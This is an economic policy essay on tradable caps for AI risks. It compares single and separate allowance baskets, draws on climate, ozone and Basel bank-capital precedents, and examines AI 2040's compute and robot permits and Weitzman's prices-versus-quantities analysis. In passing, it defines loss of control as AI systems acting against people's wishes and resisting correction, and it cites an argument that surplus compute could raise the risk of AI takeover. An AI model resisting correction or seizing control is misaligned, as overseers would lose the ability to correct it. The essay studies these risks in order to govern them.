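The length of the period matters because methane has an atmospheric lifetime of about 12 years, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. The IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, gives methane a weight of 81.2 over 20 years, 27.9 over 100 years and 7.95 over 500 years in its *Tables of greenhouse gas lifetimes, radiative efficiencies and metrics* (2021). A country that cuts a tonne of methane could therefore emit 81, 28 or 8 extra tonnes of carbon dioxide, depending on the period chosen, and no physical fact determines which period is right. Methane's weight also falls to 5.4 if scientists compare the effect on temperature at the end of 100 years instead of the heat trapped during those years.

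Schmalensee (1993), in *Comparing Greenhouse Gases for Policy Purposes*, called the choice of period "completely arbitrary". The IPCC's first report had listed weights for greenhouse gases over periods of 20, 100 and 500 years. Schmalensee, who had advised the White House on economics, recognised a trick that people who draft memos there learn, which is to put their preferred option in the middle of the list so that it looks like a reasonable compromise.

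His alternative, which follows the same logic as the condition on weights above, is for policymakers to compare the damage that each gas does. This requires a discount rate for future damage and a forecast of how fast the damage from extra warming will grow. He showed that under certain assumptions the comparison depends only on the difference between those two rates. But this shortcut works only because the gases all do their harm by trapping heat. If a gas also does another kind of harm, as CFCs do to the ozone layer, someone has to estimate its damage separately.

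AI risks are much more like the CFC case. An engineered virus and an attack on a bank's computers share no mechanism comparable to trapped heat, so a regulator would have to estimate the damage from each directly. Schmalensee adds that uncertainty and irreversible effects favour early cuts in long-lived gases, as insurance against bad news. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator might give extra weight to irreversible harms.

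The right weights also depend on the policy's goal. Tol (2015) points out that the climate convention aims to meet a target at the lowest cost, but uses a simplified version of the weights for balancing costs against damage. A government that wants to minimise expected deaths from AI could reasonably give cyberattacks a higher weight relative to pandemics than one that wants to minimise the chance of human extinction, and neither would be making a scientific mistake.

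The weight for methane has changed even with the period fixed at 100 years. It was 21 in the IPCC's first report. A United Nations table of the IPCC's 1992 estimates lists 11, because it counts only methane's direct effects. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* reports that the latest assessment gives 29.8 for methane that escapes from fossil fuels and 27.0 for methane from biological sources.

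Governments, not scientists, decide when a new value takes effect. In a 2010 UNFCCC negotiating text, the values for Kyoto's second period were still in square brackets, meaning that countries hadn't agreed on them. The parties agreed a year later, and they have until 2028 to consider the next update. An AI regulator that updated its values this slowly would be using ones set several generations of models ago.

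Still, a disputed weight can be good enough to use. In the two-risk example, doubling the correct weight wasted about 2% of the money. Regulators can also count emissions of each gas without knowing its weight, so if a new weight would loosen the cap, they can calculate by how much and issue fewer allowances. An AI regulator that relied on evaluators for both the amount of a risk and its weight would find that correction much harder to make.

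### How banks gamed their risk weights

Christoph's other precedent, bank capital, is less encouraging than he suggests. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses. Regulators multiply the size of each loan by a risk weight and require capital equal to a set percentage of the total. If that percentage is 8%, a €100 loan needs €8 of capital at a weight of 100% and €4 at a weight of 50%. The bank can hold any mix of loans that its capital covers, much as a developer under a single type of allowance can cause any mix of risks that its allowances cover.

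In 2007 Germany adopted the Basel II standard, which let banks base the weights on their own models once a supervisor had approved them. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years two banks might both estimate the same firm's chance of default while only one bank's estimate affected how much capital it needed. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used this difference to check whether banks reported honestly.

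For the same firm in the same year, banks reported a default risk 22–29% lower when the estimate determined how much capital they had to hold. This cut the capital they needed by 12.5–17.5%. Losses and interest rates on those loans were similar or higher, which suggests the banks knew how risky the loans were. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Banks that were short of capital underreported more, as did banks with more freedom over their models.

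There is little sign that banks rewrote old estimates, since the reported risk of an existing loan hardly changed when it moved to the new system. But the gap between estimates and actual defaults was much wider for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. Banks might, for example, have made more of the kinds of loan whose risk their models failed to capture, which an auditor checking only for altered numbers would not have noticed.

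The pattern extends beyond Germany. Mariathasan and Merrouche, in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk Weights*, studied 115 banks in 21 rich countries and found that average risk weights fell once supervisors approved the banks' models. Neither flawed models nor better measurement could fully explain the fall. Another version of their study, *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights*, found that when the risk of a crisis was high, the simple ratio of capital to total assets predicted trouble at banks more reliably than the risk-weighted ratio. A crude measure can therefore be more useful than a refined one that firms have learned to game, which is an argument for counting plain compute if regulators can't trust the multipliers.

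Europe Economics' *uses and abuses of modelling adjustments*, a report for the banks' trade body, cites an estimate by the Basel Committee, which writes the standards, that 75% of the variation in credit risk weights reflects real differences in risk. This is consistent with the German findings, because weights can rank most loans correctly and still all be too low, and comparing estimates for the same firm removes most real differences.

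Gaming on this scale could make a cap much less effective. In the table above, a biological weight of 2.5 is about 17% too low, which is within the range by which German banks reduced their capital requirements. That error cuts the harm avoided from 100 units to 59.

Christoph's evaluators would be independent, whereas the banks built their own models. That should help, although evaluators would still depend on developers for access and information. Their errors would also be harder to find than the banks' were. Firms default every year, so researchers could compare the banks' estimates with what happened. A regulator of catastrophic AI risks would have no such record and couldn't wait for catastrophes to supply one.

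### For and against a single allowance

The main attraction of a single allowance is flexibility. The regulator doesn't have to predict which risk will be cheapest to reduce, and if one becomes unexpectedly expensive to cut, developers can do more about another. *The Marginal Damage Costs of Different Greenhouse Gases* (2011) makes the same point about climate policy, which must cover all the gases to cost as little as possible. It also calls global warming potentials, the weights used to compare gases, "essentially random" as a guide to decisions, so one can support a single allowance while distrusting the weights behind it.

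A common market would also have more sellers than a separate market for each risk, which might have only one or two. A dominant seller like developer A would have less power over B if B could also buy from developers who had reduced a different risk.

With a single price, a developer can also compare safeguards across its whole business. If allowances cost 10 each and biosecurity risk has a weight of 3, a biosecurity measure is worth buying when it costs less than 30 per unit of risk removed. The regulator can cover a newly discovered danger by giving it a weight, without setting up a new market, but developers need no allowances for that danger until it does.

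However, developers would have a lasting reason to lobby over each weight because it affects how much they pay. If allowances cost 10 each, lowering the biological weight from 3 to 2 would save 700 for a developer with 70 units of biological risk. Its rivals in cyber work would have reason to argue for the opposite change. The regulator would find it hard to show that either side was wrong, because there is no accepted way to compare the two dangers.

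The pull towards underestimated risks can also create new ones. Viral Acharya, an economist whom Behn and colleagues cite, argued that low risk weights on mortgage-backed securities drew banks in until those securities endangered the whole financial system. If evaluators underrated the risk of one way of building AI, developers might all adopt it, and their systems would share any hidden flaw.

Finally, a single allowance doesn't limit any particular risk, even if every weight is correct. If cutting biological risk cost ten times as much as in the two-risk example, developers would cut it by 16 units instead of 30 and cut cyber risk by 53 units to make up the difference. They would still avoid 100 units of harm, but 84 units of biological risk would remain instead of 70. That exchange is acceptable if each of the 14 extra units does 3 units of harm, but not if they include the step that makes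 a pandemic possible. A regulator worried about that would want a separate cap on biological risk, much as the Montreal Protocol set separate limits for different groups of ozone-depleting chemicals.

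## Separate baskets with limited trade

With separate baskets for cyber and biological risk, a developer that cuts its cyber risk can't use the whole reduction to take on more biological risk, because the rules forbid or restrict trade between the baskets. Developers can still trade freely within each basket.

### The Montreal Protocol

The main working example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. The original text covered two groups of chemicals, CFCs, which were common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, which were common in fire extinguishers. Later amendments added more groups, such as HCFCs, which are substitutes for CFCs that destroy less ozone. Each chemical is weighted by its ozone depletion potential, the amount of ozone it destroys relative to the same mass of CFC-11. A country multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by this weight and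 adds up the results within each group. The total must stay below the country's cap for that group.

Halon-1301 has a weight of 10 and halon-1211 a weight of 3, so a country that made 3 tonnes less halon-1301 could make 10 tonnes more halon-1211. In a single basket, it could instead make 30 tonnes more CFC-11, which has a weight of 1, but the treaty doesn't allow that exchange because CFCs and halons are in separate groups. Separate groups also let governments set separate timetables. The 1987 text required rich countries to halve their CFCs by the late 1990s but only to freeze their halons. By 1992 governments had changed their minds, and they ended halon production in rich countries two years before CFC production.

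*Limitations of single-basket trading* (Daniel, Solomon and colleagues, 2012) found that putting every chemical in one basket could have endangered the treaty's early success, because many mixes of chemicals add up to the same weighted total but affect the ozone layer differently.

This can happen even when the weights are right. Suppose one gas stays in the air for 5 years on average and another for 50, but the short-lived gas does ten times as much damage in each year it stays. A unit of either gas does the same damage over its lifetime, so the two should have equal weights. If countries permanently cut emissions of the short-lived gas by 10 units a year, annual damage is 432 lower after ten years, compared with only 91 lower for the same cut in the long-lived gas. Both cuts eventually reduce annual damage by 500, but the regulator can't tell from a single cap which path countries will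 take.

Daniel and colleagues then looked at climate policy, leaving aside technological and economic limits, and found that a single basket creates less ambiguity when emissions fall quickly than when they fall slowly. The same is true of AI risks. If biological risk has a weight of 3 and cyber risk a weight of 1, and neither can exceed 100 units, a weighted cap of 300 allows any amount of cyber risk from 0 to 100. A cap of 30 allows at most 30 units of cyber risk or 10 of biological risk. A regulator that plans very deep cuts therefore has less reason to split its cap than one that expects most of the activity to continue. Daniel and colleagues recommend comparing the lost flexibility with the gain in certainty for each set of policies, and don't claim that separate baskets are always better.

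### Rules for partial trade

A regulator can also let a limited number of allowances cross between baskets. Suppose that, in the two-risk example, it caps biological risk at 70 units and cyber risk at 90, and that cutting biological risk turns out to cost ten times as much as expected. It could restrict trade in three ways:

- A quota limits how much risk developers can cover with allowances from another basket. Here, they can cover up to 5 units of biological risk with cyber allowances, at three for each unit.
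- A penalising ratio makes the exchange more expensive than the estimated difference in harm. Here, each extra unit of biological risk takes six cyber allowances instead of three.
- A one-way rule lets biological allowances cover cyber risk but not the reverse.

| Rule | Biological risk left | Cyber risk left | Cost | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 70 | 90 | 4,550 | 100 |
| One-way rule | 70 | 90 | 4,550 | 100 |
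| Penalising ratio | 75 | 59 | 3,924 | 116 |
| Quota | 75 | 75 | 3,438 | 100 |
| Free trade at three to one | 84 | 47 | 2,632 | 100 |

The quota and the ratio leave almost the same biological risk in this case, but only the quota guarantees a ceiling. If biological cuts cost twenty times, rather than ten times, as much as expected, the quota would still hold biological risk at 75, while the ratio would let it rise to about 80.

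The ratio gives better protection against a wrong weight. Under the six-to-one rule, trade can't increase total harm unless a unit of biological risk does more than six times as much harm as a unit of cyber risk. The quota has no such margin, but it limits the damage. If a unit of biological risk were ten times as harmful as a unit of cyber risk, using the whole quota would add 50 units of harm and remove 15.

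One-way trade makes no difference in the table because nobody has biological allowances to spare. It would lower costs if cyber risk were the more expensive one to cut. Developers would then reduce biological risk to 67 units and use the spare allowances for cyber risk, and the total cost would fall from 950 to about 550. The regulator has to know which risk is worse, but it doesn't need to worry that trade will push biological risk above its cap.

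### Barrett's case for separate agreements

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, also favors separate baskets, but for a different reason. Because different industries need different kinds of enforcement, he would break climate policy into separate but linked agreements on individual gases and industries. Kyoto's single basket made cuts cheaper, but weak enforcement in one part could then undermine enforcement of the whole system.

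Aluminium is one of his candidates for a separate agreement. Twelve countries accounted for 82% of production, and the industry used only two smelting technologies. Member countries could credibly threaten to restrict imports from countries that stayed out. That threat would do little for electricity, which countries rarely trade. But the two sectors are linked, because smelters use so much electricity. Once a global agreement covered aluminium, a country could limit emissions from its power stations with less fear of losing its smelters to countries without limits.

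The Montreal Protocol relies on a threat of this kind. Members may not trade ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and by 2008 the threat alone had been enough. Many of these chemicals also trap heat, and Barrett cites an estimate that the treaty had already cut greenhouse gases by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to. But he acknowledges that ozone was an easier problem. Ozone loss harmed every country, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were best placed to sell the new ones. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference in cuts came from using separate baskets.

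Barrett's clearest evidence against wide trading concerns HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that escapes when factories make a refrigerant. Kyoto let rich countries count emission cuts they paid for in poorer ones. According to the figures Barrett cites, factories could have phased out these emissions for less than €100 million, which would have freed €4.6 billion in credits for other projects. Some factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant, so they had a reason to make more refrigerant. In a basket of its own, HFC-23 would probably have had a price much closer to the low cost of cutting it. An AI scheme could create a similar distortion if it gave developers credits for fixing dangers they could cheaply create.

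Separate baskets also keep cheating on one risk from increasing another. Suppose that developers cause 100 units of cyber risk but report 60. Under a single allowance that weights biological risk at 3 and cyber risk at 1, the false report frees 40 allowances, enough for another 13 units of biological risk. With separate baskets, developers can still exceed the cyber cap by 40 units, but biological risk doesn't change. This matters if inspectors can measure one risk much better than the other.

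### Where to draw the baskets

The baskets could follow the kinds of harm regulators worry about, such as biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control (AI systems acting against people's wishes and resisting correction). Developers already divide their safety rules roughly this way. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has separate High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if a model reaches Critical.

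These thresholds apply to one model at a time, so ten models that each fall just short of the biological threshold would all pass, however much risk they create together. A biological basket would limit their combined risk, but the regulator would need a numerical risk estimate for each model, not just a level. With separate baskets, the regulator doesn't have to decide how many cyberattacks equal one pandemic, but estimating each risk is still difficult.

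Baskets for training, research and serving users would be easier to measure, because chip-hours can be the unit for all three. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their summary of a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, give the example of a rule that companies use 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for research and development. This amounts to two baskets inside each company with no trade between them. A regulator that mainly wanted to slow research could let companies use research allowances to serve customers, but not the reverse.

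The boundary between activities is hard to police, however, because the same chips can be used to train models and to serve customers. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model answers a huge number of questions, and much of that work may look like serving customers in the meter readings. The regulator would need to know who receives the answers and whether the company later trains on them.

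*AI 2040* also sets separate compute caps for AI services based on how much privacy they promise users. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes three worldwide caps, measured in H100-equivalents: 100,000 for services that keep no record of what users type, 100 million for services with a weaker, probabilistic promise, and 100 billion for services with no promise. The most private basket is a millionth the size of the least private. The critique argues that this would leave nearly all AI use open to government surveillance. In the AI Futures Project's reply, one of the scenario's writers says that the plan would still work with a much larger private share.

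The purpose of national baskets would instead be to preserve a balance between countries. If American companies could buy all of China's allowances, the world total would stay the same, but China might not accept the result. National caps can also contain smaller baskets, as they do under the Montreal Protocol.

### Capabilities that rise together

Baskets for separate risks work best when developers can reduce one risk without reducing the others. This is difficult because a general improvement from training helps with many tasks at once. A training run that improves a model's reasoning, planning and coding may make it better at ordinary office work, designing experiments and breaking into computers. Developers can separate these skills to some extent, for example by removing texts on dangerous pathogens from the training data.

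Suppose every million chip-hours of training adds 2 units of biological risk and 1 unit of cyber risk. With caps of 70 and 90, developers can train for 35 million chip-hours before they run out of biological allowances. By then they have used only 35 cyber allowances, and the other 55 are worthless. The two baskets have the same effect as one cap of 35 million chip-hours, but the regulator has to make two difficult risk assessments instead of counting chip-hours.

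More generally, if x million chip-hours add r₁x units of one risk and r₂x of another, and the caps are K₁ and K₂, then the largest permitted amount of training is

x = min(K₁/r₁, K₂/r₂).

Only the tighter cap affects what developers do. A second cap is still useful if the regulator doesn't know in advance which risk will grow faster. If a new method raised the cyber risk from training to 4 units per million chip-hours, the cyber cap would become the tighter one and limit training to 22.5 million chip-hours.

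Trade between the baskets would weaken the protection. If three cyber allowances could cover one unit of biological risk, developers would use their spare cyber allowances to train for about 43 million chip-hours, and biological risk would reach 86 units instead of 70, without any effort to reduce cyber risk in return. Kyoto had the same problem with surplus allowances, which critics called hot air. Russia's limit equalled its base-year emissions, but by 2005 it was emitting almost 29% less. Barrett warns that if other countries comply by buying such a surplus, total emissions may be no lower than they would have been anyway.

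Once a model is in use, developers can manage its risks much more independently. The risk of misuse depends on what the model can do and on how many dangerous requests get through. Suppose a model would cause 100 units each of biological and cyber risk without safeguards. A filter might cut the biological risk to 10 units and leave the cyber risk at 100. The developer can then decide separately whether to buy a better cyber filter or restrict the model's strongest hacking tools to vetted customers. Because each safeguard has its own cost, a separate allowance price for each risk can influence which safeguards the developer adds against it.

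A single cap on compute therefore suits training, while separate baskets for different risks suit deployment. A regulator could use a compute cap to limit the total growth of capabilities, and biological and cyber baskets to limit what developers make available.

However, safeguards on use do nothing if someone steals the model, or if its developer publishes it and users remove the safeguards. In those cases all the dangerous capabilities become available together, just as they develop together in training. Loss of control can also begin inside the company before any customer sees the model, so a basket for that risk would have to cover internal use and perhaps training. Separate filters can also fail together if one trick gets past all of them.

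### Baskets with only a few traders

A biological basket for frontier AI might have only three or four participants. If a new safeguard became cheap for all of them at once, they would all have allowances to sell and no buyers.

A standard economic model gives a rough idea of how much separate baskets could reduce trade. It assumes that sellers have no other use for their spare allowances, that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and that each seller chooses how many to offer while taking the others' offers as given. Under these assumptions, n equal sellers together sell n/(n + 1) of what they would sell in a perfectly competitive market. So if a regulator split a market with four equal sellers into four baskets with one seller each, trade could fall from 80% to 50% of the competitive amount, even before counting the loss of trade between baskets.

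Trading in a small basket can also reveal business secrets. If a company suddenly buys cyber allowances, its three rivals learn something about its next product. To avoid this, it may prefer to buy more than it needs or stay out of the market. A price based on two or three trades a year would also give a developer little help in judging whether a safeguard was worth its cost.

They also make punishment awkward. Barrett points out that if a treaty suspended a large seller's right to trade, the price would rise for countries that needed to buy, so they might oppose the suspension. Suspending the only seller in a basket would end trade in it. A basket for serving users could have more participants than one for frontier training, since companies can run models that others developed. But if only a handful of models posed serious biological risk, a basket for that risk would be small for both training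 and serving.

### Chips and robots in *AI 2040*

The most detailed proposal for separate AI allowances is the permit scheme in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Its recommended course, Plan A, begins with a deal between the US and China and eventually includes every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each country regulates its own companies while the others check what it is doing. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A or something similar at 5–20%.

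The caps address a problem that the deal creates, which is that companies keep building chips while superintelligence is delayed. If the deal then collapsed, Kokotajlo says, they might race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would have had without it. Robots add to the danger because they could quickly rebuild chip factories. The participating countries therefore confine industry that relies on AI to special economic zones, which they monitor much as they monitor data centres. They also let total robot and compute production grow by at most a factor of four each year.

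For 2032, the scenario caps the United States at 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Companies want more of both, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes governments auctioning the permits and using the money for a citizen's dividend. In the scenario's more exact wording, quoted in Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*, the American government pays out the "majority of compute and robot permit fees" to all adults.

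The dividend starts at $45,000 a person in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035. Buying Into the Singularity, a podcast with two of the scenario's writers, gives $10 million by 2040. With about 270 million American adults, the 2032 payment would cost roughly $12 trillion. If permits last as long as the robots and the cap has just quadrupled from 20 million to 80 million, the government would raise $12 trillion by selling 60 million new permits at $200,000 each. Compute fees would add to that, so the figures are at least roughly consistent.

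Rodriguez and Cox describe the cap-and-trade scheme as holding growth to one doubling a year. They give this figure alongside economic growth of about 85% a year, so it probably refers to the whole economy rather than to the production of chips and robots, and may not conflict with the factor of four. In the AI Futures Project's own economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year, which also fits a ceiling of one doubling a year.

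The two kinds of permit do not appear to be interchangeable. The scenario caps robots by number and compute in H100-equivalents, and it prices robot permits separately. The American caps allow 62.5 H100-equivalents for each robot. If factories would do better with more robots and fewer chips, companies couldn't exchange chip permits for robot permits. That loses output, but it also prevents companies from using surplus chip permits to add millions of robots.

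The dividend would give the public a share of income that might otherwise go to a small group of owners. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that once AI can do all essential work, physical capital such as chips and robots will become the main constraint on growth, and its share of total income will approach 100%. The paper concludes that taxing capital or broadening its public ownership would be most likely to reduce inequality permanently. Auctioned permits would capture some of the same income, but only while the caps were tight enough to keep permit prices high.

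One criticism is that the caps are far too generous to make a collapse of the deal safe. Growth by a factor of four a year would raise the American compute cap from 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032 to 320 billion in 2035. Tom Davidson, whom *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* names among the plan's constructive critics, compares the accumulated compute to dry tinder. He argues that if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI, the extra chips could make one possible and greatly raise the risk that AI takes over. Researchers might also have learned much more about safety by then, which would lower the risk. Kokotajlo answers that the deal should require data centres built after it began to be destroyed, so that a collapse returns both countries to roughly where they started.

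It would also be hard to agree on what counts as a robot. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that humanoid robots have the most complex computing systems, while industrial robots are among the least compute-intensive. If every robot needs one permit, companies will use their permits for the most valuable machines, and they may build one large robot with many arms instead of several small ones. Weighting permits by type of robot would reduce that incentive, but governments would then have to agree on the weights.

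Dividing the robot cap between the United States and China may be harder still. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *China to invest 1 trillion yuan in robotics and high tech industries*, China's share of new industrial robots rose in ten years from around a fifth of the world total to more than half. The United States would object to caps based on the robots each country already has. Equal caps per person would still give China about four times as many robots as the United States, but they would probably narrow China's lead, so China might object to them. The two countries' interests are roughly reversed for compute, where the United States is ahead. They might therefore settle both caps in one bargain, with China making concessions on robots and the United States on chips, even if companies could never exchange one kind of permit for the other.

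The scenario has no fixed procedure for such disputes. In one episode, American regulators want to ban a Chinese training method that Chinese regulators consider safe, and the two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that international agreements are supposed to leave governments fewer disputes to settle by force, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system does. It adds that any procedure one country would accept is likely to be unacceptable to the other.

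In the AI Futures Project's reply, the writer says the team debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better design. He argues that even a loose arrangement, with open research and each country able to destroy the other's compute, would be much better than the present situation. The critic responds that the lack of structure is itself an obstacle, because Chinese and American leaders would have to make their economies vulnerable to a rival before knowing how the two countries would settle disagreements.

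## How uncertainty bears on the choice of design

In the two-risk example, the regulator could predict what developers' cuts would cost. A real regulator has to set its rules before anyone knows those costs, and its estimates of harm will be rough too. The possible size of the errors in its cost and harm estimates affects the choice between one market and several, and also the more basic choice of whether to cap the risky activity or to tax it and let developers decide how much to do.

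### A fixed quantity or a fixed price

Under a cap, the regulator knows how much of the activity there will be but not what an allowance will cost, whereas under a tax it knows what developers will pay per unit but not how many units they will use. A regulator with perfect information could get the same result either way. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out which does better when information is imperfect.

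Let q be the amount by which developers cut the activity. Marginal cost rises as they cut more, with a positive slope, C''. The benefit of a cut is the harm it avoids. Each further unit usually avoids less harm, so marginal benefit falls with a negative slope, B''. The regulator chooses the target q̂ at which it expects marginal cost and marginal benefit to be equal, and p is their common value. Near the target,

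marginal cost = p + C''(q − q̂) + a

marginal benefit = p + B''(q − q̂) + b

The cost shock, a, has mean zero and variance σ². Developers know its value when they decide how much to cut, but the regulator doesn't. The benefit shock, b, also has mean zero and, for now, is assumed to be independent of a.

A cap produces a cut of q̂ whatever the shock. Under a tax of p, developers cut until their marginal cost equals p, which gives a cut of q̂ − a/C''. They cut less when cutting is expensive and more when it is cheap, which saves σ²/(2C'') on average. But the cut now varies, and falling short of the target by one unit does more damage than exceeding it by one unit prevents. This changes the average benefit by B''σ²/(2C''²), which is negative. The advantage of the tax over the cap is the sum of the two:

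Δ = σ²(B'' + C'')/(2C''²)

A tax is better than a cap if the marginal cost curve is steeper than the marginal benefit curve, and worse if it is flatter. Greater uncertainty about marginal cost (a larger σ²) increases the difference between the two but doesn't change which is better.

Suppose the shock is +2 or −2 with equal probability, so σ² is 4, and C'' is 2. Under a tax, developers cut one unit less or one unit more than the target. The table compares both instruments with what a regulator would choose if it knew the shock in advance.

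| B'' | Ideal adjustment to the cut | Loss under a cap | Loss under a tax | Advantage of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.67 units | 0.67 | 0.17 | +0.5 |
| −10 | 0.17 units | 0.17 | 4.17 | −4 |

Quantity never adjusts under the cap and always adjusts by a full unit under the tax. When B'' is −1, adjusting by a full unit is closer to the ideal than not adjusting. When B'' is −10, a full unit is five-sixths of a unit too much, and an error of any given size does far more damage.

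Weitzman's "quantity" is an order to each producer to make a set amount, so it leaves out the gains from trading. Suppose there are ten equal developers whose cost shocks are independent, so that high and low costs partly cancel out. If B'' is −10 and the other numbers stay the same, a tax beats ten separate orders by 0.5. A tradable cap beats the orders by 0.9, because allowances move to the developers with the highest costs while the total stays fixed. But if the same shock hits every developer, trading saves nothing. AI developers buy similar chips and learn from one another's methods, so their shocks probably overlap a good deal.

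### When the formula favours a cap more strongly

The benefit shock, b, doesn't appear in the formula. Neither a tax nor a cap responds to it, so a regulator that misjudges harm loses the same amount on average with either. But Weitzman shows that if costs and harms tend to rise together, the advantage of the tax falls by s/C'', where s is the covariance of the two shocks.

In AI, shocks to marginal cost and marginal harm could easily be linked. If a new training method gets more out of every chip-hour, a developer loses more revenue by giving one up, and each chip-hour may also do more harm. A tax would then let developers use more compute just when the regulator would want less. Even a weak link can matter. In the first row of the table, the tax loses its whole advantage if marginal harm rises by 0.5 whenever marginal cost rises by 2.

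Uncertainty about the slope of marginal cost also favours a cap. Suppose developers are equally likely to ignore changes in price or to respond twice as strongly as the regulator expects. This too would reduce the tax's advantage in the first row of the table to zero. Weitzman concludes that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can.

Governments may still disagree about which instrument to use. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that when pollution crosses borders and the uncertainties are independent, each jurisdiction does best by applying the original formula to its own costs and benefits. A country that counts only the harm to its own people faces a flatter marginal benefit curve than the world as a whole, so it may choose a tax where a world regulator would choose a cap.

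### Smooth harms and thresholds

If each extra unit of AI activity does about the same harm, B'' is close to zero. This is roughly true of spam and of pollution from the electricity that data centres use. A tax equal to the marginal harm suits such cases because missing the target by a few per cent does little damage.

If harm jumps at a capability threshold, such as the point where a model can guide an amateur through making a virus, B'' is very large in magnitude there and a cap is better. Weitzman's example is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* follows the same logic in proposing a hard cap on research compute for sudden risks and a progressive tax for smoother ones. But a cap on everyone's total compute won't help if the danger comes from a single large model.

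The answer may change if nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose that crossing it does 1,000 units of harm, and that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 units of activity. Each extra unit in that range has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, so it adds 10 units of expected harm. Expected marginal harm is then flat across the range, and the formula favours a tax. If the regulator knew that the threshold was between 149 and 151, each unit in that range would add 500 units of expected harm and units below it would add none, which favours a cap. So a regulator that knows less about the threshold can have a weaker case for a cap.

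That result holds only if the harm is small enough to be worth risking. Suppose the catastrophe does 100,000 units of harm instead of 1,000. Each unit of activity above 100 then adds 1,000 units of expected harm. If developers can get down to 100 at a marginal cost of only 50 (in the same units as harm), they should cut activity to exactly 100, the edge of the safe range. Marginal harm jumps from zero to 1,000 at that point, which again favors a cap. A tax of 50 would leave activity above 100 whenever cuts cost more than expected, and a tax of 1,000 would make developers give up a lot of harmless activity.

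Developers may also learn about the danger as they go. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a developer that privately learns whether its technology is beneficial or harmful. The developer can stop at any point but can't undo what it has already developed. Given the same beliefs, it would take the technology at least as far as the regulator would. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, or how quickly, so it looks for the rule that does best in the worst case.

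The resulting rule is a fixed fee to begin, no tax on further work, and then a hard quota. A developer that finds bad enough news will stop on its own, as the more cautious regulator would want, and a tax on each further step would only distort that decision. The quota is for cases where a developer is just hopeful enough to continue but the regulator would have stopped.

A simple tax per unit can perform arbitrarily badly here. In the worst case, the developer learns nothing for a while. After that, bad news could arrive at any time, and as long as it doesn't, the developer becomes just confident enough to continue. This pattern is natural for rare, extreme harms, because a technology that could cause a pandemic seems safer with each year that passes without one.

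Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the quota should change as the regulator learns more, but only in response to the regulator's own beliefs. Their model has a single developer, so it can't show whether quotas should be tradable, and protecting against the worst case may sacrifice large benefits if that case is unlikely. The model does give a reason for a cap even when uncertainty about where a threshold lies makes expected harm look smooth.

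### Price collars

A regulator can combine a limit on quantity with a price. Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed such a scheme in 1976, and *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington, 2010) describes how it works. The regulator issues a fixed number of tradable licences. A firm that pollutes more than its licences allow pays a penalty for each extra unit, and a firm that pollutes less receives a smaller subsidy for each unused licence. Nobody will pay more for a licence than the penalty or sell one for less than the subsidy, so the market price stays between them.

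A price collar does the same thing by changing the number of allowances. Montero (2004), in *Markets for Environmental Protection*, explains that the penalty is equivalent to selling extra allowances at a ceiling price, and the subsidy to buying some back at a floor price. The cap loosens a little if cuts prove expensive and tightens if they prove cheap.

Suppose that p is 10 in the earlier example. Under a plain cap, the allowance price is 12 after a bad shock and 8 after a good one. If B'' is −1, a collar from 9.33 to 10.67 makes developers adjust their cuts by the ideal 0.67 units. If B'' is −10, the ideal collar is wider, from 8.33 to 11.67, because the regulator wants the quantity to change less. With perfectly flat marginal harm, the floor and ceiling would meet at 10 and the collar would become a tax. As marginal harm gets steeper, the ideal collar widens toward the plain cap's price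 range of 8 to 12.

The collar works perfectly here because there are only two possible shocks. With more possible shocks, a single floor and ceiling can only approximate the ideal response. Roberts and Spence also described a version with many types of licence, which make the price rise in steps that follow marginal harm. With enough steps it gives the ideal result, but it is much more complicated. Kennedy and colleagues point out that even for the simple version, a regulator usually can't calculate the best penalty and subsidy without knowing how firms' actual costs are distributed.

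A price ceiling is risky if harm has a threshold, because the regulator promises to sell as many allowances as developers want at that price. Suppose B'' is −10 and the ceiling is 11.67, but the shock turns out to be +6 instead of +2. Developers then buy allowances for about 2.2 extra units, when the ideal is 0.5. The regulator could instead sell only a limited reserve at the ceiling price and let the price rise once the reserve runs out. That would protect developers from moderate cost shocks and still put an absolute limit on the activity.

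### When to join two markets

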